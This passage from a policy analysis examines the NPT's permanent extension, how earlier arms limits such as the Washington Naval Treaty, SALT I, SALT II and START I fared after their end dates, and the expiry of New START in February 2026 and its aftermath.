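Many non-nuclear-weapon states had already tried another route in 2017, when they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its parties from having such weapons. According to BASIC, frustration with the NPT and the lack of progress on disarmament was a major reason for the new treaty.

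The ban treaty avoids the bargaining problem of 1995 because its supporters could write it without any nuclear power's consent and without endangering the NPT. But it binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has done so. Perera's *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026) reports that the parties adopted nine decisions by consensus at that conference. Agreement is easier among governments that have all renounced nuclear weapons. The treaty can add to the stigma attached to these weapons, but it gives its members nothing to withhold from the states that own them.

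Einhorn says that some governments withhold support for stronger non-proliferation measures until there is progress in disarmament. One such measure is the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access. This tactic has the same drawback as a threat to let the NPT expire, because a state that holds up better inspections also knows less about what its neighbours are doing.

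### The gains from permanence

Supporters claim three main benefits. The easiest to observe is that a failed conference no longer puts the treaty's survival in doubt. The NPT stayed in force after the failures of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. Membership has grown from 178 to 191 parties since the 1995 conference, although this partly reflects the treaty's broader appeal and the small number of states left to join.

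A second benefit is a stable legal basis for safeguards. Pilat (2020) explains in *A World Without the NPT Redux* that if the NPT ended, the duty to accept inspections under Article III would end too, and presumably so would the safeguards agreements made under it. Older arrangements might still cover some imported material and equipment, but large amounts of material have no such fallback. Suppliers would have less assurance about how buyers used their exports, and the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, which use IAEA safeguards for verification, would also face difficulties.

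Pilat, who advised the American delegation in 1995, presents his account as a cautionary tale, not a forecast. He expects a gradual loss of confidence and does not think many states would build weapons at once. The legal dependence is nevertheless plain from the treaty's text. Inspections also expanded under the permanent treaty. By 2010, 166 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force and 102 were applying the Additional Protocol, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Permanence made it sensible to invest in a lasting system, but the push for stronger inspections came from the discovery, before the 1995 decision, that Iraq and North Korea had broken the rules.

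The third claimed benefit is that states have less reason to hedge, meaning to build up the means of making a bomb in case they need one later. Einhorn's example is plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which can serve either a power or a weapons programme. The claim is the converse of Foster's and Graham's warning about a known end date. It is plausible, but nobody can observe which plants governments would have built under a different clause. Governments that held back may have done so because of cost, American protection or lack of interest.

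Permanence also has not stopped states from hedging when they had other strong motives. North Korea left the treaty and built weapons, and Iran enriched uranium far beyond what a power station needs while still a party. Arbatov sees growing interest in national nuclear weapons among American allies in Europe and Asia that doubt US protection.

### A decision due in 2020

A 25-year extension chosen in 1995 would have run out in 2020, and what happened then would have depended on the kind of extension. The table is based on the assumption of 191 parties and, as in Article X.2, decisions by a majority of all of them, which is 96.

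| Choice in 1995 | If the parties decided nothing in 2020 | What a majority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | The treaty continues | Nothing under Article X.2; individual states could withdraw |
| Rolling extension that continues by default | It continues to 2045 | End it, with 96 votes |
| Rolling extension that needs a vote | It expires | Continue it, with 96 votes |
| One 25-year period | It expires | Probably nothing under Article X.2; a new agreement would bind only the states that joined it |

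People who argue about this counterfactual often have different forms of extension in mind. Jeffrey Knopf, an American scholar of non-proliferation, told the PIR Center that if the treaty had been extended for only another 25 years, he did not believe the parties would have extended it again, and the world might now have no NPT. His argument is legally strong if he means a single period, because the parties might have had no power to hold a second vote. Fahmy prefers a rolling extension, which would have been much less dangerous if renewal were the default.

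It would also have carried much less leverage. To use it in 2020, 96 governments would have had to vote to end a treaty that most of them regard as essential to their security, and the nuclear powers could reasonably have doubted that a majority would do so. In 1995, governments could withhold permanence, which the nuclear-weapon states wanted, without ending the treaty.

A rolling extension that needed a vote would have given dissatisfied states real power. If only 130 parties had attended, as in 2026, 35 of them could have ended the treaty by withholding support. Attendance would surely have been higher for such a vote, as it was in 1995, and with all 191 parties present, ending the treaty would have taken 96 holdouts. But some holdouts might have demanded action on Israel instead of disarmament, and others an end to criticism of Iran or Russia.

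The failed review conferences do not show that a vote on keeping the treaty would have failed. They worked by consensus, so a single government could prevent agreement, as Russia did in 2022. A government can reject an eight-page conference text and still vote to keep the treaty. Delegates at the 2026 conference voiced general support for the NPT throughout, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

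If the NPT had required periodic renewal, a missed deadline might have been a greater danger than a lost vote. The pandemic delayed the 2020 review conference until August 2022. Because the treaty was permanent, the delay had no legal effect, and an extension that continued by default would have been equally safe. But if the treaty had needed a positive vote by a date in 2020, governments would have had to improvise one during a global shutdown or argue later about whether the treaty was still in force.

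Adlan Margoev, a Russian researcher, imagines that the nuclear-weapon states would have behaved better if they had needed the other parties' consent to renew the treaty. He doubts that Western delegates in 2022 would then have insisted on wording they knew Moscow would reject. This is plausible for the last few years before a vote, but much less so for the decade after 1995, when a 2020 vote would still have been remote. Leverage over a government also does not always extend to its legislature. President Clinton signed the CTBT, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

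The vote count also leaves out how governments would have prepared for 2020. The nuclear powers might have offered new reductions to secure support, as Margoev expects, while some non-nuclear-weapon states might have built enrichment plants in case the treaty lapsed, as Einhorn fears. Both could have happened at once, and the record since 1995 does not show which would have mattered more.

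## What happened when earlier arms limits reached their end dates

The NPT's parties made the treaty permanent, so nobody found out what would have happened at the end of another fixed term. Other arms limits did expire, with very different results. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington Naval Treaty ended. When the SALT I freeze on missile launchers expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep observing it, and largely did for more than eight years.

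Informal observance means keeping to limits that have lost their legal force or never had any. Governments commit to it through political statements, usually on condition that the other side does the same, and can end it without a notice period.

### The battleship holiday

The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan (60 per cent of the American total), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also stopped nearly all new construction of capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, known as the building holiday. The main exceptions were two British ships and some French and Italian replacements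 from 1927.

The treaty continued by default and needed two years' notice to end, so 31 December 1936 was only the earliest date it could end. The first deadline for notice was the end of 1934, and a power that missed it by a month would have delayed the treaty's end by only a month.

In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the holiday on battleship construction to the end of 1936 and agreed to take nine older capital ships out of service. They also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, for which the Washington treaty had set no totals. Restraint was attractive because the first replacement battleships would otherwise have been due in late 1931, during the Depression.

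The provisions of the 1930 treaty had different durations, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Most of it ended in 1936, the rules on aircraft carriers were to last as long as the Washington treaty, and Part IV, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, had no time limit. The powers were to meet in 1935 to write a replacement.

By then Japan had decided to leave. Its naval planners had long wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which they considered enough to defend against a fleet crossing the Pacific. For capital ships, the difference between 60 and 70 per cent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. In 1934 the Japanese government demanded equality. According to the UK Parliament's treaty records, it gave notice on 29 December, two days before the first deadline. Time magazine reported that the whole world had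 long expected the move.

When the treaty ended, Japan also gave up a protection it valued. The treaty had barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American possessions nearest Japan.

The treaty required all five powers to confer within a year of any notice. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out in January when the others refused it equal tonnage. In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the total tonnage of each fleet (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). According to the text at the National Library of New Zealand, it was to last until the end of 1942, and Britain was to open consultations on a successor in late 1940. But in 1938 the three governments raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because Japan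 would not disclose what it was building, and war broke out the following year.

The American, British and Japanese navies began no battleships between 1923 and 1936, then began nine in 1937 and 1938, with a combined tonnage of more than 360,000. Britain began five, all in 1937, and the United States began two. Japan began the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, which carried 18-inch guns and, at over 60,000 tons each, were far larger than anything the treaty had allowed.

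All three navies had prepared while the treaty was still in force. Japanese designers began work on the *Yamato* in 1934, and Britain ordered its first two ships in July 1936. Foster and Graham feared that states would do the same if they knew when the NPT would end.

The end date was only one reason for the building. The holiday had delayed replacements. The treaty treated a battleship as due for replacement after 20 years, and by 1937 most of the ships in the three fleets had reached or were near that age. Britain also had to consider Germany, which was outside the Washington treaty and had begun the *Bismarck* in July 1936. Permanent limits could also fail in those years. In March 1935, Germany repudiated the arms restrictions in the Treaty of Versailles, which had no end date.

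### Keeping the SALT I freeze after it expired

The SALT I Interim Agreement was much less restrictive. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (1972) barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It also capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. But it left the most active part of the competition open, because both sides could put newer missiles in existing launchers and any number of warheads on each missile.

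Neither government intended to leave a gap at the end of the five-year term. Talks on a successor, SALT II, began in November 1972. Two years later President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that SALT II would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985. Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* shows that they expected to finish it in 1975.

To add pressure to meet the deadline, the chief American negotiator had also warned in May 1972 that the United States could be justified in withdrawing from the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement within five years. The five years passed without one, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

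The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977. That August, in *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*, President Jimmy Carter had approved a proposal for "parallel, unilateral statements". The United States and the Soviet Union would each say that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the SALT II talks continued and the other side kept to the agreement too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* dates the American announcement to 23 September and the Soviet one to 25 September.

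A new treaty seemed close. In late September, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Carter that the talks were in the "home stretch", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Carter wanted a limit of 1,200 on missiles with multiple warheads, one of the main ceilings under discussion, and Gromyko offered 1,250. If either government had started building new launchers that autumn, it would have risked the agreement for little gain.

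Separate statements also avoided a legal difficulty. The Interim Agreement had no extension rule, and American law barred the government from accepting limits on its arms except by treaty or act of Congress. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* had already concluded that a president could order agencies to observe the 1972 agreements before Congress approved them. Both governments observed the agreements from the signing in May 1972 until they took effect that October. They used much the same method when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, although Carter planned to consult Congress.

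The United States and the Soviet Union could still check on each other after the SALT I freeze expired. They had always monitored the freeze with satellites and other national means, not inspectors. The commission that handled compliance questions belonged to the ABM Treaty, which remained in force.

### SALT II, which never took effect

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, later falling to 2,250. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers carrying cruise missiles. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States never ratified the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each government still said it would comply if the other did.

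President Ronald Reagan disliked the treaty but kept this policy. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), he recalled deciding in 1982 that the United States would not undercut either SALT agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He said he wanted to encourage serious negotiations on reductions.

Informal observance was better at maintaining ceilings than at securing reductions. During the final stage of the SALT II negotiations, Time reported that the United States had about 2,150 missiles and bombers and could add more, while the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300. The Soviet Union never made those reductions because they depended on the treaty taking effect.

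SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985. *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* (1986) recalled that Reagan had promised in June 1985 to "go the extra mile" and continue observing it. The United States dismantled an older Poseidon missile submarine to make room for a new one. The Soviet government still accused Washington of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* argued that unconditional American compliance would give Moscow no reason to comply.

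American policy did not change when the treaty's planned end date passed. This is weak evidence about the effects of expiry, though, because the treaty had never been in force, so there were no legal obligations to end.

Reagan ended the policy on 27 May 1986. In a statement published by the State Department, he said that future decisions on American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, issued later, gives a continuing pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason. The alleged violations included testing a prohibited new type of missile and encoding test data that the United States needed for monitoring.

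The limits were also about to become harder for the United States to meet. In May 1986 it was still replacing old weapons with new ones and giving up little. A new Trident submarine added 24 missile tubes, while retiring two old Poseidon submarines would remove 32. Those retirements kept the country in "technical compliance" for at least several more months, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. But the Air Force was also fitting cruise missiles to its B-52 bombers, and soon the United States would have to retire a usable missile for each additional bomber. It passed the ceiling of 1,320 with a single B-52 on 28 November 1986. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the timing fits the second one well.

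No rush to build launchers followed. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, the United States had nearly 2,250 missiles and bombers in September 1990, and the Soviet Union had 2,500. These totals are close to those of the late 1970s, although the counting rules had changed. The competition in warheads had continued under the SALT limits. Reagan (1986), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, complained that the number of Soviet strategic warheads and bombs had quadrupled since 1972.

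### Fourteen months without START inspections

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. By July 2009, five months before the treaty expired, Russia had 3,897 warheads on 809 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had 5,916 warheads on 1,188 missiles and bombers, but the 1,188 included nearly 350 empty silos, converted submarine tubes, and retired or converted bombers that the treaty still counted.

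Neither Russia nor the United States wanted to extend START for five years, as the treaty allowed. Both found the inspection procedures costly. Russia planned to put three warheads on a new missile, the RS-24, which START would have limited to one. American officials wanted to be able to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles. Some also objected to sharing flight data from the old missiles they used as targets in missile defence tests. If the talks on a successor had failed, an extension could have kept these restrictions in place until 2014.

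In September 2006, more than three years before START expired, the two governments had begun discussing what should follow it. Russia wanted another detailed treaty, while the Bush administration preferred voluntary visits and notifications. The parties held the required meeting on an extension in November 2008, but agreed only to leave the options open for the incoming Obama administration.

Formal negotiations began in April 2009, less than eight months before START expired. The Washington Times (2009) reported that once the new treaty was clearly going to be late, the negotiators also tried to write a binding "bridging mechanism" to keep some inspections going, but did not finish that in time either. On 4 December, Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, promised in The White House's *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (2009) to continue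 working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty". American officials said that the statement did not make the old treaty binding.

The statement was not enough to keep the inspectors in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Russian official had said earlier that Russian law would allow inspections only under a legally binding agreement. Russia carried out its last inspection at an American bomber base on 1 and 2 December. The American monitors who had counted every missile leaving the Votkinsk factory for 15 years also left.

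Nearly a year later, the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, wrote in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* (2010) that the United States had had no data exchanges or inspections since the expiry and was relying only on satellites and other national means. She warned that American understanding of Russian forces would diminish over time. She was urging the Senate to approve New START, so she had reason to stress the danger, but the loss of information was real.

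New START took effect on 5 February 2011, 14 months after START I expired. Full data exchanges were interrupted for longer. Collina (2011), in *New START in Force; Missile Defense Looms*, reports that the first since July 2009 was to begin on 22 March and that inspections could resume in April.

Neither side had increased its forces in the meantime. The first count under New START showed 1,537 deployed Russian warheads and 1,800 American ones. Russia was already below the new limit of 1,550, which it did not have to meet until 2018. The 2002 Moscow Treaty also still required both countries to reduce their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, although it had no inspections of its own.

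However, Russia deployed the RS-24, a three-warhead missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Delay* reported that one of the four bases at Teykovo already had it. Russia stayed under the ceilings, which it had no wish to exceed, but dropped a restriction that would have hindered this deployment.

### Why some limits outlasted their texts

| Limits | Talks at the end date | What restraint cost | Views of the balance | Afterwards |
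|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1936 | Japan had walked out | Ageing battleships with no replacements | Japan demanded equality | Nine battleships begun in two years |
| SALT I, 1977 | Close to agreement | Little, since new missiles and warheads were allowed | Unequal, but a treaty with equal ceilings was expected | Observed until 1986 |
| SALT II, 1985 | Under way, with no agreement near | Little at first, more by late 1986 | Equal ceilings, but the United States alleged cheating | Abandoned after five months |
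| START I, 2009 | Four months from signature | Little for the ceilings, more for the rules on new missiles | Equal ceilings | Forces stayed low, but inspections stopped |

Talks helped keep both sides within the expired limits in 1977 and 2009 because both expected a new treaty soon and did not want to jeopardize it. But talks alone are not enough, since American and Soviet negotiators were also meeting in Geneva when Reagan dropped the SALT limits.

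How much a limit interfered with a government's plans is a better guide to whether the government kept to it. Governments kept to ceilings that required little or no change in their plans and stopped when a limit blocked a weapon they wanted, as with the *Yamato*, the cruise-missile bombers and the RS-24. For Russia in 2009, building up would also have been expensive, because it was retiring old missiles faster than it was replacing them.

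Dissatisfaction with the ratio seems to matter most when a state sees no way to correct it. In 1972, Congress asked that a future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Five years later, the Americans could tolerate an expired freeze that favoured the Soviets in submarine launchers, because SALT II would replace it with equal ceilings. Japan had no such prospect in 1936, since the other powers had already rejected its demand.

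These influences are difficult to separate with only four cases. Japan had left the talks, wanted larger ships and rejected the ratio, so its behaviour fits all three explanations equally well. The other cases involve the same two rivals, which already had thousands of warheads and could watch each other's launchers from space. Their restraint is weak evidence of how a dozen states would behave, or of how well limits would hold on something satellites cannot see. The cases also cannot show how the same governments would have acted under permanent treaties. Japan might have built the *Yamato* anyway, and the United States might have left a permanent SALT agreement in 1986.

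Both governments must also be willing to observe a treaty's limits informally after it expires. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's terms for a year after it expired, and President Donald Trump replied that "if it expires, it expires", according to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026).

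## New START from extension to expiry

Article XIV of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set a term of ten years from 5 February 2011 and allowed an extension of up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had blocked inspections for more than three years by then, so people disagree about how much was lost when the treaty expired.

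### Why there could be no second extension

Unlike START I's rule, New START's clause refers to a single period, and both sides understood this to mean one extension. The Russian state news agency TASS describes "a single five-year extension", and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* calls it a one-time option. The parties took the full five years at once, so the question of whether the clause permitted two shorter extensions totaling five years never arose.

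After that, the limits could stay legally binding only through a new agreement or an amendment. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect as the treaty did, through ratification by both countries. In the United States, that requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, only six more than necessary. The 2021 extension needed no such vote because the Senate had already approved the clause permitting it.

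On the day the treaty expired, President Donald Trump posted that the United States should have a new agreement "rather than extend New START", although the treaty's terms no longer allowed an extension.

### What inspectors could count

The central limits, including the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, became binding on 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect, and so applied for eight of its fifteen years. Both countries met them on time.

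The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains how the parties counted warheads. For missiles, they counted the re-entry vehicles actually on board, each carrying one warhead. Because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. A fleet of 50 bombers would add 50 to the total but could carry at least 800 weapons. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so both countries could later exceed the ceilings without building anything new.

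According to the U.S. Department of Defense, each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. Before visiting a missile base, the inspectors had a list showing how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

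The two governments also exchanged a complete database every six months and notified each other when weapons moved. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission met at least twice a year to settle disputes.

### Two days to spare

In late 2020, as the treaty's original end date approached, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The administration had also tried that year to bring China into the talks, without success.

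On 13 October 2020, three weeks before the American election, the American envoy Marshall Billingslea announced a "gentleman's agreement" at the highest levels to freeze both arsenals and extend the treaty. Russia denied it within hours, according to Defense News' *Russia denies New START ‘gentleman’s agreement’ with US* (2020). The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Kremlin did not intend to give Trump a foreign policy success just because of the election.

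The deadline gave Washington less leverage than it had hoped. Russia wanted an extension, but it could wait to see who won the election. President Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed to the full five years on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. Some members of the House Armed Services Committee later called his decision "naive".

### Suspension

The United States and Russia had already paused inspections by agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic, along with the commission's meetings, and Russia later refused American requests to restart them, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Russia formally barred inspectors from its bases in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the commission that November. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation of the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START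 Fact Sheet*.

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. He said Russia would return only if that support ended, and that future talks must also cover the British and French arsenals. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the treaty's central limits. The United States called the suspension unlawful and responded by withholding its own data and denying Russia inspections of American bases.

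New START had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Withdrawal would have freed both countries from the ceilings. Russia instead suspended the treaty and shut out the inspectors. The United States did not accept the suspension as valid and still treated the ceilings as legally binding.

American intelligence found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in the years that followed. The State Department's compliance report for 2024 said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Three successive annual reports on the treaty said that the United States could not confirm Russian compliance with that limit without inspections. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines fairly well, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

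### Putin's offer and Trump's answer

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes him as saying the offer would help to "avoid provoking a further arms race".

That day, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the proposal sounded "pretty good". Trump called it a good idea in October, but no negotiations followed. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026 that it had never received a formal reply. The treaty lapsed the next day. Trump then called it "a badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated" and said he wanted a modernized treaty that would last, according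 to *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Arab News).

### Was there a six-month understanding?

On the day New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian negotiators had reached an informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, where they were also discussing the war in Ukraine. An American official said the two sides had agreed "to operate in good faith" and to discuss updating the treaty. Another source said that in practice they would observe its terms for at least six months while they negotiated.

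Leavitt said the same day that she knew of no such deal. On 6 February the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an "understanding" that both countries would act responsibly and start talks soon. He did not confirm any six-month commitment to the limits, though many reports took his statement as support for the Axios story. When reporters asked him about such a commitment, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to Fortune (2026).

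On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, gave the clearest denial. Asked whether the two countries were quietly keeping to the old limits, he replied, "I know of no such agreement," according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

These statements are consistent if the negotiators discussed a six-month arrangement and their governments never adopted it. FAS noted at the time that neither president had approved one. The promised talks did not follow either. Even without an agreement, Russia has publicly promised to stay within the old limits if the United States does. On 11 February its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was observing a moratorium on exceeding the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He expected the United States to stay within them for the foreseeable future,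 but Washington has made no matching promise. In that respect the position is weaker than in 1977, when both governments pledged to keep observing the expired SALT I freeze.

Even a firm six-month deal would have been hard to enforce. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits without its definitions or verification. It gives the example of the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that Moscow can treat as intermediate-range or long-range as it suits. Under New START, the two governments had agreed rules and a commission for such disputes.

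### What each side could add, and what it has added

Both countries could exceed the old ceilings without new missiles by "uploading", which means moving warheads from storage onto missiles that have room for more. The FAS estimates below date from February 2026.

| Force | Possible increase | Time or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | From 400 warheads to at most 800 | Slow and costly; some silos would take years to refill |
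| US submarine missiles | 400 to 500 warheads, or 800 to 900 at the theoretical maximum | Many months, as each submarine returns to port |
| US bombers | Up to about 800 weapons | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | Constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian submarine missiles | 200 to 300 warheads | Constraints similar to the American ones |
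| Russian bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Relatively quick |

If the United States and Russia loaded as many warheads as they could onto their missiles and bombers, each country's deployed arsenal would nearly double. FAS considers this very unlikely. Military planners want some missiles to carry few warheads so that they can strike a single target without firing eight warheads at once, and live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and attack.

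The most concrete American preparation concerns submarines. To comply with New START, the Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, Congress provided $62 million to reopen them, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had stored nuclear capacity it could use "if directed by the president".

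No inspection results or exchanged data show the size of either force in the months since the treaty expired. The best public evidence that the United States had not made a large increase by the summer comes from Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. In July he accused Washington of wanting a free hand, but said it was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads, only about its readiness to load more onto its missiles and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report by Russian state media. Gatilov had good reason to announce an American breach if he knew of one. Russia was still keeping its moratorium in August, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Россия и США полгода живут без контроля над вооружениями* (2026). Since Russia had made the moratorium conditional on American restraint, this suggests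 that Moscow had not seen the United States exceed the limits.

The quiet first months after New START expired reveal little about what the treaty had been preventing, because forces might well have stayed near the old ceilings in 2026 with or without a treaty. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), from a British defence research institute, predicted that neither country could begin a major build-up soon. The new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is 81 per cent over budget, and Russia's Sarmat missile has failed prominent tests. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, said in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that the Pentagon would not want uploading warheads to compete with the replacement of its ageing missiles, submarines and bombers.

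### Talks about talks

The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). Trump had been less strict in January, when he told The New York Times that he would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage and that the United States and Russia must make cuts first.

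Russia's stated position has also varied by speaker. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov acknowledged American signals about discussing some issues bilaterally but said a full dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In early September, the foreign ministry repeated that the conditions did not exist, according to Vedomosti's *МИД России* (2026). Three weeks later, Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

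On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held an unprecedented summit in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

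The next day, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Ryabkov said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer but gave no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association was also skeptical, noting in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries had already been holding a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without producing any arms control agreement. He proposed that all five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

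In early December 2026, there were no binding limits on American or Russian long-range weapons, no inspections and no negotiations. Only Russia's conditional promise remained, and the one-year period Putin had proposed in September 2025 would end on 5 February 2027.

### How much did the end date destroy?

One view is that the United States and Russia let New START's limits expire while they still worked. FAS observes that both countries had planned their modernization programmes assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators two days before it expired that if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began to expand its forces, Russia could add warheads to its deployed missiles much faster than the United States. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that a formal agreement, unlike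 informal restraint, creates a shared understanding that cheating matters.

Rubio and DiNanno argue that New START had little value left by the time it expired. In an essay published on 6 February, Rubio wrote that Russia had made the treaty unworkable when it suspended it in 2023, according to RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026). Some Democrats share part of this criticism. Thomas Wright, who worked on strategic planning in Biden's White House, called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension" and thought the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding the return of inspections.

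The treaty's parts stopped working at different times and for different reasons:

| Part | When it stopped | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 2020 | A pandemic pause, then Russia's refusal to resume |
| Data exchanges and notifications | 2023 | Russia's suspension and American countermeasures |
| Legal force of the ceilings | 5 February 2026 | The end date |
| Actual restraint | No known large breach by either side | Continues without a legal duty |

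Russia's suspension did far more than the treaty's end date to stop verification. Both countries still appear to have largely respected the ceilings until the last day, apart from the possible small Russian excess in 2024. "Hollow" is therefore a fair description of the inspection system after 2022, but it overstates the damage to the ceilings.

The legal change also affected the two countries unequally. Russia had suspended the treaty and already regarded its observance of the ceilings as voluntary, so its position barely changed on 5 February. The United States had insisted that the treaty still bound both parties, so it gained freedom of action. It also lost its legal grounds for objecting if Russia deployed more warheads or interfered with American satellites. CFR notes that the loss concerning satellites could matter in a crisis, when analysts might mistake interference with an early-warning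 satellite for the start of an attack.

Besides his complaint about compliance, DiNanno told the Geneva conference that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", and that New START left out Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons. RUSI adds that the treaty did not cover Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile. Many of these gaps were old. American negotiators knew in 2010 that the treaty did not cover short-range weapons, and the Senate's approval came with a commitment to pursue limits on them.

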